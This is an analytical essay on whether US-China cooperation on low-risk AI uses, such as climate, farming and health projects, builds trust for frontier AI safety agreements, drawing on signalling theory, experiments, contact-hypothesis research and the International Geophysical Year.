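# Does cooperation on low-risk AI applications build trust for frontier safety agreements?

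## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Joint work on harmless uses of artificial intelligence (AI) is a common proposal for rival states that cannot yet agree about the dangerous ones. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sets out a typical version in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). China and the United States would run pilot projects within United Nations frameworks, in climate monitoring, disaster management, early warning of epidemics, farming and basic education, while also holding talks about the hazards of advanced AI, such as losing control of it. Sun promises only "a modest improvement in overall China–U.S. relations" from the pilot projects, and mentions "mutual trust" in a different paragraph, about dialogue on ethics and law.

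Other writers go further. In October 2024 Sun and Sun, in *China-US joint efforts can ensure AI helps all*, wrote that exchanges between the two countries' engineers and companies "can enhance technological mutual trust". Anthony De Luca-Baratta, in The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, proposed a joint institute for AI safety research, and then a treaty "as trust builds between the two countries". That is a claim of carry-over, meaning that cooperation in one field affects cooperation in another, more dangerous one. But the proposal starts with safety research rather than low-risk work on crops or storms. The popular idea that harmless projects build trust, which then leads to limits on dangerous AI, combines the beginning of one essay with the end of another, and none of the three essays contains the whole chain.

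Some advocates want low-risk joint projects even if they lead to nothing further. Two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Brookings Institution, began a project in 2022 on how Americans and Chinese outside government could work together on health, climate and food. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* states that its recommendations are meant to serve American interests in a healthier and safer world, not to smooth relations between the two governments. By that standard, a joint project on dry farmland succeeds if the farms produce more, and its success is not evidence that trust grew.

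Beijing seems to hope for more than that. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated earlier official AI talks with Washington partly as a "cooperation pillar" for the whole relationship, much like past climate talks. The United States came to discuss national security and technology governance.

### Terms

A low-risk AI application is a civilian use of AI whose failure or misuse would not cause a catastrophe. For example, if a program that estimates harvests from satellite pictures goes wrong, a ministry buys too much grain. "Low-risk" refers only to the technology, and these applications can still be politically contentious. CSIS and Brookings chose climate-friendly farming as a hard test for their ideas because Congress was already suspicious of Chinese investment in American farmland and Beijing wanted to depend less on American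 food. *The Effectiveness of Science Diplomacy between Adversarial States* (Rüland, 2023) makes the general point that secrecy and suspicion between rivals can easily turn a minor technical matter into a question of national security.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In April 2026 one example was Claude Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that Anthropic declined to release it to the public. Some people use "frontier" for any model that could pose large-scale risks, even if it is far less capable than the leading models. The difference matters because checking an agreement is probably much easier if it covers only the most capable systems (*Mechanisms to Verify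 International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

A frontier safety agreement is a commitment between states to limit, test or report on the dangerous capabilities of frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of one, though no two governments have signed anything like it. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above a set threshold and monitors every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Countries would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request.

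The United States and China matter most because they build most of the AI that such an agreement would cover. Together they account for the majority of global progress in AI, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). If only one of them adopted safeguards, terrorists or criminals could turn to the other's models. Kyle Chan of Brookings, interviewed in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, calls this "safety arbitrage". Sun holds that no global framework can function without both countries. The two countries are also a useful case for studying whether cooperation in one area carries over to another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries,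 while cooperation on AI between the two governments has been far more limited.

### Four grades of carry-over

Suppose a joint project on flood forecasting goes well. What follows could be any of these, in rising order of difficulty:

1. More cooperation in the same field. The forecasters move on to droughts. Strictly speaking nothing has carried over yet, since droughts are no more dangerous a subject than floods, but advocates often count it.
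2. Personal contacts and working institutions. People on both sides know whom to call, and their meetings survive a bad year. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, record. These are a Track II dialogue: talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments.
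3. Talks about dangerous capabilities. Governments themselves discuss what frontier AI could do in the wrong hands, or out of anyone's hands. They may add confidence-building measures, which are modest steps such as a hotline or a notification, meant to reduce fear and misunderstanding.
4. Verified limits on those capabilities. Each state gives something up and lets the other check. Verification is the means of checking, from satellite pictures to inspectors in a data center.

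Evidence for one grade is not evidence for the next. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) reports that joint American–Chinese research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down. Experts were meeting and writing together, which is the second grade, but this did not produce the third at the time.

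Declarations can also be mistaken for agreed limits. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was a mutual declaration rather than a formal agreement, because each side already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. Nobody inspects whether either side complies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that in 2015 both countries promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. That promise failed because compliance was also hard to check. It depended on each side's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge.

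### Three tests, and two ways to be fooled

A historical case supports the claim only so far as it passes three tests. One is that the harmless work came before the agreement it supposedly helped, which rules out some attractive examples. De Luca-Baratta wants to copy the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute that Washington and Moscow founded in 1972 to build bridges between East and West. The two governments signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons that same year. De Luca-Baratta reasonably presents the institute and the arms agreements as products of the same détente, but the dates don't support a claim that the institute's research prepared the agreements. At most, the years of talks about founding it could have helped.

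If cooperation on low-risk applications contributed to a later safety agreement, somebody must have carried that influence, and there would be traces of it. For example, a scientist from the joint project might later advise a negotiator, a treaty might include a procedure that the project worked out, or an official's memoir might credit the earlier work. General friendly feeling is too vague to count. According to a CSIS paper, every major issue that Washington and Beijing negotiated effectively over the past 45 years was handled by empowered officials who had taken time to get to know each other. A friendship between two hydrologists is different, unless one of them has influence with a minister.

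The remaining test is a comparison with rivals who did no harmless joint science. If those rivals reached similar agreements about as often, the joint science did not make the difference. This test is the hardest to apply because few pairs of rivals have ever been in a position to negotiate about weapons or technologies of this importance. The best comparison available is often the same two countries in a different decade, when much else had changed too.

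All of this is needed because two errors make carry-over look more common than it is. One is reverse causation, where better relations produce joint science and an observer concludes that joint science produced better relations. Dates alone cannot rule this out. A science agreement is easy to reach and can follow an improvement in relations within months, while an arms agreement may take years, so the science will seem to have led to the arms agreement even if it contributed nothing.

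There is good reason to take seriously the possibility that cooperation depends on existing political relations. The CSIS project's case studies include American work with China on HIV/AIDS in the early 2000s, which built on Washington's policy of engagement, and American–Soviet projects during the Cold War, which the leaders' own decisions had made possible. Cooperation can also stop when relations worsen. Kimmel notes that China suspended talks on climate change as well as military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

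The wider literature on science diplomacy supports the same conclusion. Science diplomacy means using scientific cooperation to improve relations between states, or using diplomacy to make such cooperation possible. *Science diplomacy and the improvement of the world order*, a conference paper from July 2026, reviews cases that include Soviet–American polio vaccine trials, the joint Apollo–Soyuz space flight and volcano research with North Korea. It provisionally finds that international politics influences scientific cooperation much more than the reverse, though it says cooperation has some diplomatic use as a channel that stays open.

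The other error is selection bias. People rarely commemorate failed projects or write papers about them, so the cases they remember are mostly successes. This happens even in careful work, such as Rüland's study of when science improves relations between enemies. Rüland looked only for collaborations that had lasted a long time despite severe tension and had helped estranged governments communicate. An online search found just a few, and one of them, American–Cuban work on marine conservation, became the case study. Research designed this way can show how a success came about, but not how many similar projects failed, and Rüland says that findings from a single case do not generalize. The CSIS case studies have the same limitation, since each explains how a particular cooperation succeeded.

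### Where people disagree

Sun's pilot projects fit the view that rivals should begin with shared benefits, because such work requires little from either government. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for US–China relations?* (2026) uses "low-hanging fruit" to describe work that can go ahead even in tense periods. Each success should then make a harder subject a little easier to raise.

Others would start with shared dangers. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that "mutual trust is not a prerequisite" for serious talks about slowing frontier AI, because the fear of losing control of it gives both governments enough reason to talk.

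A more sceptical view is that leaders approve or cancel scientific cooperation and security talks together, depending on whether they want to improve relations or start a quarrel. If so, the choice of a first project hardly matters, except as a way to keep people talking.

Finally, some think a country loses more than it gains by cooperating with a rival. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic cite the American reactor builder Westinghouse, which began working with China in 2006. Thieves linked to the Chinese government stole its designs, and by 2020 it faced a state-owned Chinese competitor.

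Not everyone fits within one of these camps. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, but he still wants a narrow dialogue backed by the pressure of export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would confine official talks to shared technical risks, like those who start from dangers, but would leave red lines and restrictions on releasing models until "a minimum level of trust" has returned. They therefore agree with the advocates of harmless projects that some trust must come before limits, but disagree about which kind of cooperation builds it. The 2025 draft treaty comes with a hypothetical path towards verified limits, which also starts with AI itself and includes no projects on harvests or storms. Its first steps are a joint declaration by the two heads of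 state, a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some sharing of data about chips.

Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Western security thinkers treat trust as something rules and transparency can gradually build, while Chinese diplomats more often see it as a precondition for cooperation than as a product of it. Xiao still favors limited exchanges on subjects such as accidents and misuse, but to reduce the chance of miscalculation, not to create trust. If Beijing reasons this way, a new joint project on floods may be a sign of trust that already exists, and adding more projects would not by itself create any.

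## How could joint work on harmless projects create trust about dangerous ones?

If Chinese diplomats treat trust as a precondition, advocates of joint flood forecasting have to explain how it would help. Scholars of international relations offer four possible explanations. Cooperation might spread because one field of work depends on the next. A rival's conduct in the project might reveal its intentions. The people involved might come to trust each other. The project might also create institutions and a vocabulary that negotiators can use later.

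### Cooperation that spreads from field to field

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, made the classic case in the 1940s that governments should cooperate on common needs, such as food or the control of epidemics. He expected a peaceful world community to grow out of that work. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain that in this approach, called functionalism, each agency's task would determine its form and scope, and changes in popular support mattered more than changes among elites. Its unlikely admirers included Hans Morgenthau, best known for treating world politics as a struggle for power, who was lending out a well-worn copy of Mitrany's pamphlet in 1965.

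Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, studied how Western Europe integrated after the Second World War and identified a mechanism he called spillover. According to Ziegler, the basic claim is that if European countries cooperate in certain fields, cooperation in other fields will follow. In functional spillover, cooperation in one field creates a practical need for cooperation in another. For example, countries that create a common market for coal and steel find that it works badly while each railway charges foreigners more for freight, so they have a reason to cooperate on transport as well. Niemann and Schmitter note that, besides practical need, Haas and the other "neofunctionalists" also gave a large role to supranational institutions with influence of their own, organized interests, and changing attitudes among elites.

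A joint flood forecasting program needs readings from river gauges, and it soon needs satellite images and rules for moving data across a border, but it never needs a limit on the training of frontier AI. Functional spillover therefore predicts more cooperation in the same field or a neighboring one, which is the easiest grade of carry-over, and gives no reason to expect verified limits on training.

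The political side looks weak too. No institution above Washington and Beijing could press them to cooperate further. Haas also assumed, in a passage that Ziegler quotes, that people would pursue their interests by "whatever means are made available by the prevailing democratic order", and Chinese hospitals and farmers cannot lobby on those terms.

Scholars have doubted since the theory began whether other regions could repeat Europe's experience. Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, described integration as a historical fact in Europe while disintegration seemed to prevail elsewhere, and asked whether others could imitate the European example. He later concluded that it had been a mistake to apply spillover to regional projects in the Third World. Europe was also an unusually easy case in one respect, because by the time France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel, both feared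 the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. The two had recently been enemies, which makes their example attractive to anyone who hopes to reconcile rivals, but the United States and China have no common protector.

### What a rival's conduct reveals

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, defines trust as one state's estimate of the probability that another prefers to return cooperation rather than exploit it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do so with costly signals, which are acts that require more sacrifice than a state with hostile intentions would accept.

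Kydd developed the argument in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) lays it out clearly. In it, two states interact twice. A state that cooperates while the other takes advantage loses the same amount whether it is benign or hostile. Only a hostile state gains by taking advantage, so only a hostile state gives up a gain by holding back. There is therefore always some level of stakes at which a benign state will risk cooperating first and a hostile one will not.

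The stakes of the first interaction should therefore be low but not trivial. If they are trivial, a hostile state will also cooperate and wait until it can gain more by cheating. Joint storm forecasts have this problem. A government that meant to cheat on a frontier safety agreement would lose almost nothing by sharing typhoon tracks first, and might even be the more eager partner.

A revealing act doesn't have to come from a joint project either. In 1958 the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on Communists at home, which encouraged American officials to mend relations with Egypt. Foreign governments might draw similar conclusions about a country that passed a law slowing its own AI laboratories.

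### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how little a harmless project reveals. Suppose American officials put the chance that China is trustworthy at 0.4. (Chinese officials could do the same sums about the United States.) They believe that 95% of trustworthy rivals would honor a harmless project, and that 90% of untrustworthy ones would too. The project succeeds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives their new estimate:

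(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90) = 0.38 / 0.92 ≈ 0.41

The officials have learned almost nothing, because almost any rival would have passed. Suppose they instead propose an intrusive inspection, which 80% of trustworthy rivals but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would accept. If China accepts, the same formula raises the probability that it is trustworthy from 0.4 to about 0.73.

| | Trustworthy rivals that pass | Untrustworthy rivals that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
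|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless project | 95% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Intrusive inspection | 80% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.14 |

A harmless project that collapses damages trust far more than a success builds it, because everyone expected the project to work. The inspection is also risky, because on these numbers the rival refuses 56% of the time, and the estimate then drops to 0.14.

Suppose mutual compliance is worth 1 to each side, being cheated is worth −2, and having no agreement is worth 0. If p is the probability that the rival is trustworthy and will comply, signing is worth p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. One accepted inspection is enough to raise p above that threshold, while harmless projects would have to succeed about 21 times in a row to do the same.

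Requiring 21 successes in a row is strange, because even a trustworthy rival, which honors each project with a probability of 95%, would manage it only about a third of the time. The figure of 21 also depends on each success being independent evidence, which is doubtful. A rival may honor every harmless project for the same reason, that it gives up very little by doing so. In the extreme case, the officials learn nothing from the twenty successes after the first, and their estimate stays at 0.41.

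### Trust or verification

The threshold of 0.67 depends on how much a cheated party loses, and verification can reduce that loss. Suppose inspectors or sensors would expose a breach within weeks, before the cheater gained much, so that the loss falls from 2 to 0.5. Signing is then worth p − 0.5(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds one-third, so the original estimate of 0.4 is enough without any joint projects.

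In general, if the loss from being cheated is L, the threshold is L / (1 + L). Inspection limits that loss, so a state that can check its rival needs less confidence in it. Trust and verification can therefore partly replace each other. Accepting inspection is also a costly signal. This simple calculation omits the possibility that monitoring could persuade an untrustworthy rival to comply.

Frontier AI could be a much harder case. If a single undetected breach might lead to a catastrophe, the loss could be 20 rather than 2. The threshold would then rise to 0.95, and reaching it from 0.4 would take 63 successes in a row on harmless projects. Such high stakes make verification more valuable, but they also require it to catch almost every breach.

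Advocates of joint projects can reasonably reply that somebody has to build the verification equipment. An inspector who wants to know what a data center is running needs equipment that the host trusts not to leak its secrets and that the inspector trusts to give accurate readings. Neither government is likely to accept a device that the other designed alone, so engineers from both countries would have to develop it together, much as American and Soviet teams tried out measuring methods at each other's nuclear test sites. Verification never replaces trust completely, because each side needs some trust in the other before it lets the other's engineers near a data center.

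The reply is sound, but it supports only certain projects. If two countries develop tamper-proof sensors together, cheating harms the victim less, whereas joint work on harvest estimates has no such effect unless the two sides deliberately use it as practice. For instance, they could try to confirm which program a data center is running, using a weather model that neither country minds revealing.

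### Small steps in the laboratory

Kydd's argument is about perfectly rational states, and people may not behave that way. Yoder and Haynes tested it on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random to play two rounds and gave each player either benign or hostile incentives. Benign players earned the most when both players cooperated ($1 in the second round), while hostile players earned the most by cheating a partner who cooperated. Players knew the probability that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds, but not which type their partner was. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second.

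The players responded to the stakes roughly as Kydd predicted. When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was only weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of those moves, but they were much less willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players did best when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

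Benign pairs still cooperated less than the theory predicts. Even at the most favorable stakes, they did so in the second round just over 40% of the time. With a two-thirds chance of a benign partner, the peak was 54%. Initial distrust hindered cooperation in the laboratory, although Kydd holds that benign states can always reassure each other, however distrustful they are at first. When only a third of players were benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at middling stakes. Some players were too pessimistic. Where it made sense for a benign player to cooperate in the first round, those who did guessed their partner's type correctly 79% of the time, against 65% for those who did not.

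A related experiment in *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) suggests how large the first step should be. It used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by being selfish, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Players could take tokens for themselves or give their partner three times as many. Each pair played twice, with ten tokens divided between the two rounds. Pairs earned most when roughly a third of the total was at stake in the first round. When the first round was much smaller, more people cooperated in it only to keep their partner cooperating, so early cooperation was a poorer guide to what they would do next. The temptation to be selfish in the second round also grew.

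Some players learned on their own to start small. In the sessions where players could propose the split, 36% tended to start small in the early games and 54% did by the end. Players in these sessions also earned about 10% more in the later games than players whose split the computer had chosen at random, partly because they picked better splits. But even among fairly balanced splits, pairs earned about 19% more when a player had made the choice. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that people learn something about a partner's character from the stakes the partner proposes. If that applies to diplomacy, a rival who will discuss only harmless projects also reveals something about its character.

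In July 2010, economists at Renmin University of China in Beijing tested what happens when partners start with a small stake and then jump to a large one. They recruited 256 people, mostly students, and sorted them into groups of four. In every round, each member had 20 points and could contribute either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. Otherwise, those who had contributed lost their stake. Some groups faced a high stake, usually 14 points, from the beginning. Others played six rounds at 2 points and then jumped to the high stake. In a third set of groups, the stake rose by 2 points at a time.

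When all the groups reached the high stake, 66.7% of those that had climbed gradually succeeded. Only 33.3% of those that had jumped straight there did, though around 70% had succeeded at the low stake a round earlier. Groups that began at the high stake succeeded 16.7% of the time, and their results over the high-stake rounds were not statistically different from those of the groups that jumped. Each schedule had only 18 groups, so the percentages are imprecise. Still, the jump looks uncomfortably like the popular proposal for AI, in which a few years of crop monitoring lead to a treaty on the most dangerous technology either country has. Advocates would need to add intermediate steps, such as notifying each other of accidents or testing models together.

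Even the results from the gradual schedule may overstate the case for starting with harmless projects. Nobody in the Beijing game could profit by letting the others down, whereas a state that secretly broke a frontier safety agreement might gain a great deal. The steps in the game were also larger versions of the same task, while moving from harmless projects to a safety agreement would mean changing the task. When the economists reshuffled the players into new groups, 86.1% of those from the gradual schedule contributed in the first round, compared with 73.9% of the others, but the difference had disappeared by the second round.

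Games played for a few dollars are weak evidence about how governments behave. Yoder and Haynes argue that students are probably less rational than policymakers. If so, it is reassuring that even students responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted, and governments might cooperate more often. But the laboratory removes some of the difficulties governments face. Players knew the exact odds that a partner was benign, while officials have to guess and will disagree with each other. A partner's incentives also stayed fixed throughout a game, while a country can change its leader. Yoder and Haynes therefore regard their experiment as an easy first test. Failing it would cast serious doubt on a theory, but a theory that passes still needs testing under harder conditions.

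### Trust between people

Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, points out that suspicious leaders can misread signals and dismiss almost any concession as a trick. He argues that leaders who have built trust face to face are better at recognizing a sincere signal, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are the best-known example. But a leader's trust does not bind everyone else. The Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, held a friendly summit in Lahore in February 1999. Within months, their countries' soldiers were fighting near Kargil in Kashmir.

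Experts can also carry ideas between rivals. Emanuel Adler studied what political scientists call an "epistemic community", a network of specialists whose recognized knowledge gives them influence over policy. He traced how American strategists developed the idea of nuclear arms control around 1960 and how it then spread to the Soviet Union. Because those experts were discussing nuclear weapons themselves, Adler's account supports expert talks about frontier AI much better than it supports talks about low-risk uses of AI, such as growing crops.

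A joint project on crops relies on the broader hope that people who work well together will come to think better of the other side in general. Psychologists call this the contact hypothesis. Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice when their members meet as equals, cooperate, share a goal and have the support of the authorities. A well-run joint laboratory could meet all these conditions.

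Early results were impressive. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that contact between groups reduced prejudice by 0.43 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). People's attitudes also seemed to improve toward the other group as a whole, and even toward groups that had not taken part. But many of the studies were not experiments, so some of the effect may come from people who already liked the other group seeking its company.

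*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) therefore included only the 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the effects later. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reports that the average effect in these studies was 0.39 standard deviations, but only 0.016 in the three whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan beforehand. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard) later combined 61 papers and found an average effect of about 0.3, along with worrying signs that researchers were leaving weak results unpublished.

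Lowe tried to avoid that problem by searching public registries where researchers state in advance what they will measure. The search yielded 41 experiments with results, covering 39,623 people in 23 countries. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which is like raising the share of people who answer yes to a question from 50% to 54%. In-person programs that met all of Allport's conditions did no better than the others. Contact changed people's views of the particular people they had met more than their views of the other group as a whole. However, the median program involved only an hour of contact, so years in a shared laboratory might do more.

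In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa reports a field experiment in northern Iraq that directly tested whether goodwill extends beyond the setting where it arose. Mousa worked with amateur Christian soccer players whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Each of 42 teams received three extra players for a two-month league, and random assignment determined whether those players were Muslims or fellow Christians. The analysis covered between 183 and 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

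The effects within soccer were large. Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team the next season and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Mousa found no clear change away from the field. All the players received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and an invitation to a mixed social evening, but those from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to take up either.

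Mousa suggests several reasons, including that the war had left deep distrust and that driving to Mosul takes more time, money and courage than voting for a fellow player. However, in an exploratory analysis, players on mixed teams that reached the final did behave more tolerantly towards Muslim strangers. A joint project that achieves something spectacular might likewise build more trust than one that merely goes smoothly.

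A newer experiment in Lebanon was less encouraging. In *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) studied Lebanese and Syrian adolescents and some of their parents, 1,455 people in all. The adolescents attended a 12-week support program of weekly two-hour classes, which were either mixed or single-nationality. The mixed classes had little effect on prejudice. They made the adolescents, mainly the Lebanese, somewhat less willing to join mixed activities afterwards, although participants reported getting better at resolving conflicts. Lessons in empathy worked a little better, but only in single-nationality classes.

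Mousa and colleagues also looked for changes among the parents and found none. If adolescents' experiences don't change the views of parents they live with, a hydrologist's experience may not change the views of a defense minister. However, the adolescents themselves changed so little that they had little goodwill to pass on. The backlash among the Lebanese, the dominant group, is also a warning. Mousa and colleagues found signs that some of them had bad experiences or felt their status was under threat, and both Washington and Beijing are sensitive about their status in AI.

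These experiments measured the attitudes and behavior of individuals, but a government's actions depend on who holds which office. In one way, this makes the Iraqi results more useful to diplomats than they first appear, because the effects among people who had played in the same league were strong and lasted for months. If the engineers on a joint project later advise the negotiators on frontier AI, goodwill doesn't have to spread to strangers. It would have to if the engineers went back to a ministry of agriculture, and no experiment has tested whether goodwill can spread from one ministry to another.

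### Institutions and a common vocabulary

A joint project can help later negotiators even if nobody involved becomes friendlier. It may leave behind a signed procedure for exchanging data, or a secure room where engineers from both countries have worked before. Yoder and Haynes mention a stronger version of the idea, in which a state sends a costly signal by joining an institution that restricts what it can do. A joint forecasting center would hardly restrict anyone, so its value would come from the procedures.

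The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an American who proposes talks on AI safety, with accidents in mind, may seem to be proposing talks on security, which could include weapons and spying. Teams that have drafted a technical document together in both languages will already have run into such problems and may have agreed on how to handle them.

Some low-risk AI applications would give more practice for frontier safety agreements than others. If Chinese and American hospitals wanted to test a medical-imaging program together, they would have to agree on what counts as an error, which scans to use, and how outsiders could test the program without being able to copy it. Governments would face much the same questions when testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. Hardly any of these questions would come up if the two countries worked on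 a shared map of harvests.

In the worked example, procedures and definitions of this kind would reduce the trust an agreement needs by making checking easier and more reliable, but they would not change the estimate of 0.4.

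## Did the International Geophysical Year lead to arms control?

The International Geophysical Year (IGY), which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, is the best historical example for advocates of harmless joint science. During the Cold War, scientists from 67 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, followed a common plan to study the earth, its oceans and its atmosphere. Eleven months after the IGY ended, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also banned most kinds of nuclear test. Issues in Science and Technology's *The International Geophysical Year* (2026) takes the usual view that the IGY "led directly" to the Antarctic Treaty. Declassified American records suggest that the two were connected, but that trust played little part.

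### What the scientists shared

Korsmo (2007), in *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year*, traces the plan to a dinner party in Maryland in April 1950, hosted by the physicist James Van Allen. Two of the guests, the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman and the American radio engineer Lloyd Berkner, decided it was time for another "polar year" of coordinated observations, like those of 1882–83 and 1932–33. Chapman pointed out that the sun would be most active in 1957–58. The International Council of Scientific Unions, an umbrella body for scientific societies, took up the idea and extended it from the poles to the whole planet. Members of the organizing committee represented branches of science rather than countries.

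The program grew to cover nearly all the earth sciences, from earthquakes and glaciers to ocean currents and the upper atmosphere. Many such measurements were military secrets at the time, so the organizers asked every country to use standard methods and share the results freely. The United States and the Soviet Union each hosted a World Data Center, and a third was spread across Europe and Japan. In principle, any researcher who could reach a center had a right to use it.

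The Soviet Union did not belong to the council and took 18 months to accept a 1953 invitation to take part. But by 1955 it was offering 15 of the 48 research ships and three new seismic stations in the Arctic. NOAA's *International Geophysical Year*, a page by the American weather and oceans agency, lists seven Soviet bases in Antarctica and seven American ones, including one shared with New Zealand.

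Much of this outlasted the IGY. Korsmo notes that permanent international committees on Antarctic, ocean and space research grew out of it. These committees are good evidence for the two easiest grades of carry-over: more cooperation in the same field, and institutions that survive.

### What they kept back

The openness did not extend to rockets. In Brussels in 1955, the Soviet delegates presented plans in every field except rockets and satellites. One of them, N. Pinus, sat through the working group on those subjects with an interpreter, apparently speaking no English. At a later Soviet embassy reception, an American scientist thanked Pinus for the invitation, and he replied in perfect English and walked away.

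The Soviet Union announced a satellite program in 1956, and the two sides agreed to use compatible tracking equipment. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shocked Western scientists, who were meeting their Soviet counterparts in Washington at the time to discuss rockets and satellites. At the IGY's last general meeting, in Moscow in 1958, the two delegations left unresolved their disagreement about which satellite data to exchange.

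Both governments had military reasons to take part. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, approved the satellite only after hearing that it would not divert attention or resources from the intercontinental missile that was to carry it. Berkner had been executive secretary of the US Research and Development Board, which coordinated science for the armed forces. Korsmo found that the board's panels had looked into every IGY topic five to ten years earlier. The US Navy wanted to know about sea ice because it expected to fight the Soviet fleet in the far north, and the upper atmosphere mattered for military radio.

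This makes the IGY a weak signal of good intentions, since a government planning a war would have wanted the same data.

Communist China did not take part. The US State Department had encouraged Taiwan to join and discouraged the mainland from doing so, and Beijing withdrew in protest at Taiwan's participation. The dispute over who represented China kept Beijing out even though the research covered subjects as uncontroversial as earthquakes and auroras.

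### From research stations to a treaty

Before the IGY, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 the British and Argentines clashed at Hope Bay, on the disputed peninsula. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Governments agreed to set these disputes aside during the International Geophysical Year (IGY) so that scientists could work wherever they needed to. Hayton (1960) describes this in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* as a gentleman's agreement that allowed no political gains, and notes that it lapsed when the IGY ended. Governments kept to it until then. Soviet scientists built stations in the sector that Australia claimed, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged observers.

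In May 1958, with eight months of the IGY left, President Dwight Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries with IGY programs in Antarctica to negotiate a permanent arrangement. In *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower (1958) wrote that no example of international cooperation "has been more successfully demonstrated". Diplomats held about sixty secret meetings before the formal conference opened in Washington in October 1959. The twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on December 1.

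The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica, though soldiers may help with research. It also bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a territorial claim. Each of the original parties may send observers to inspect any station at any time. Under Article II, freedom of research continues "as applied during the International Geophysical Year".

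The timing and the documents therefore make a strong case that the scientific cooperation carried over into the treaty. The cooperation came first, it supplied the list of countries to invite, and the treaty's text mentions it. The IGY also served as an 18-month trial in which governments left their territorial claims unsettled without losing them. The idea predated the IGY, however. Inside Story recounts that the treaty took over a compromise from the Escudero Plan, which Chile had proposed in 1948.

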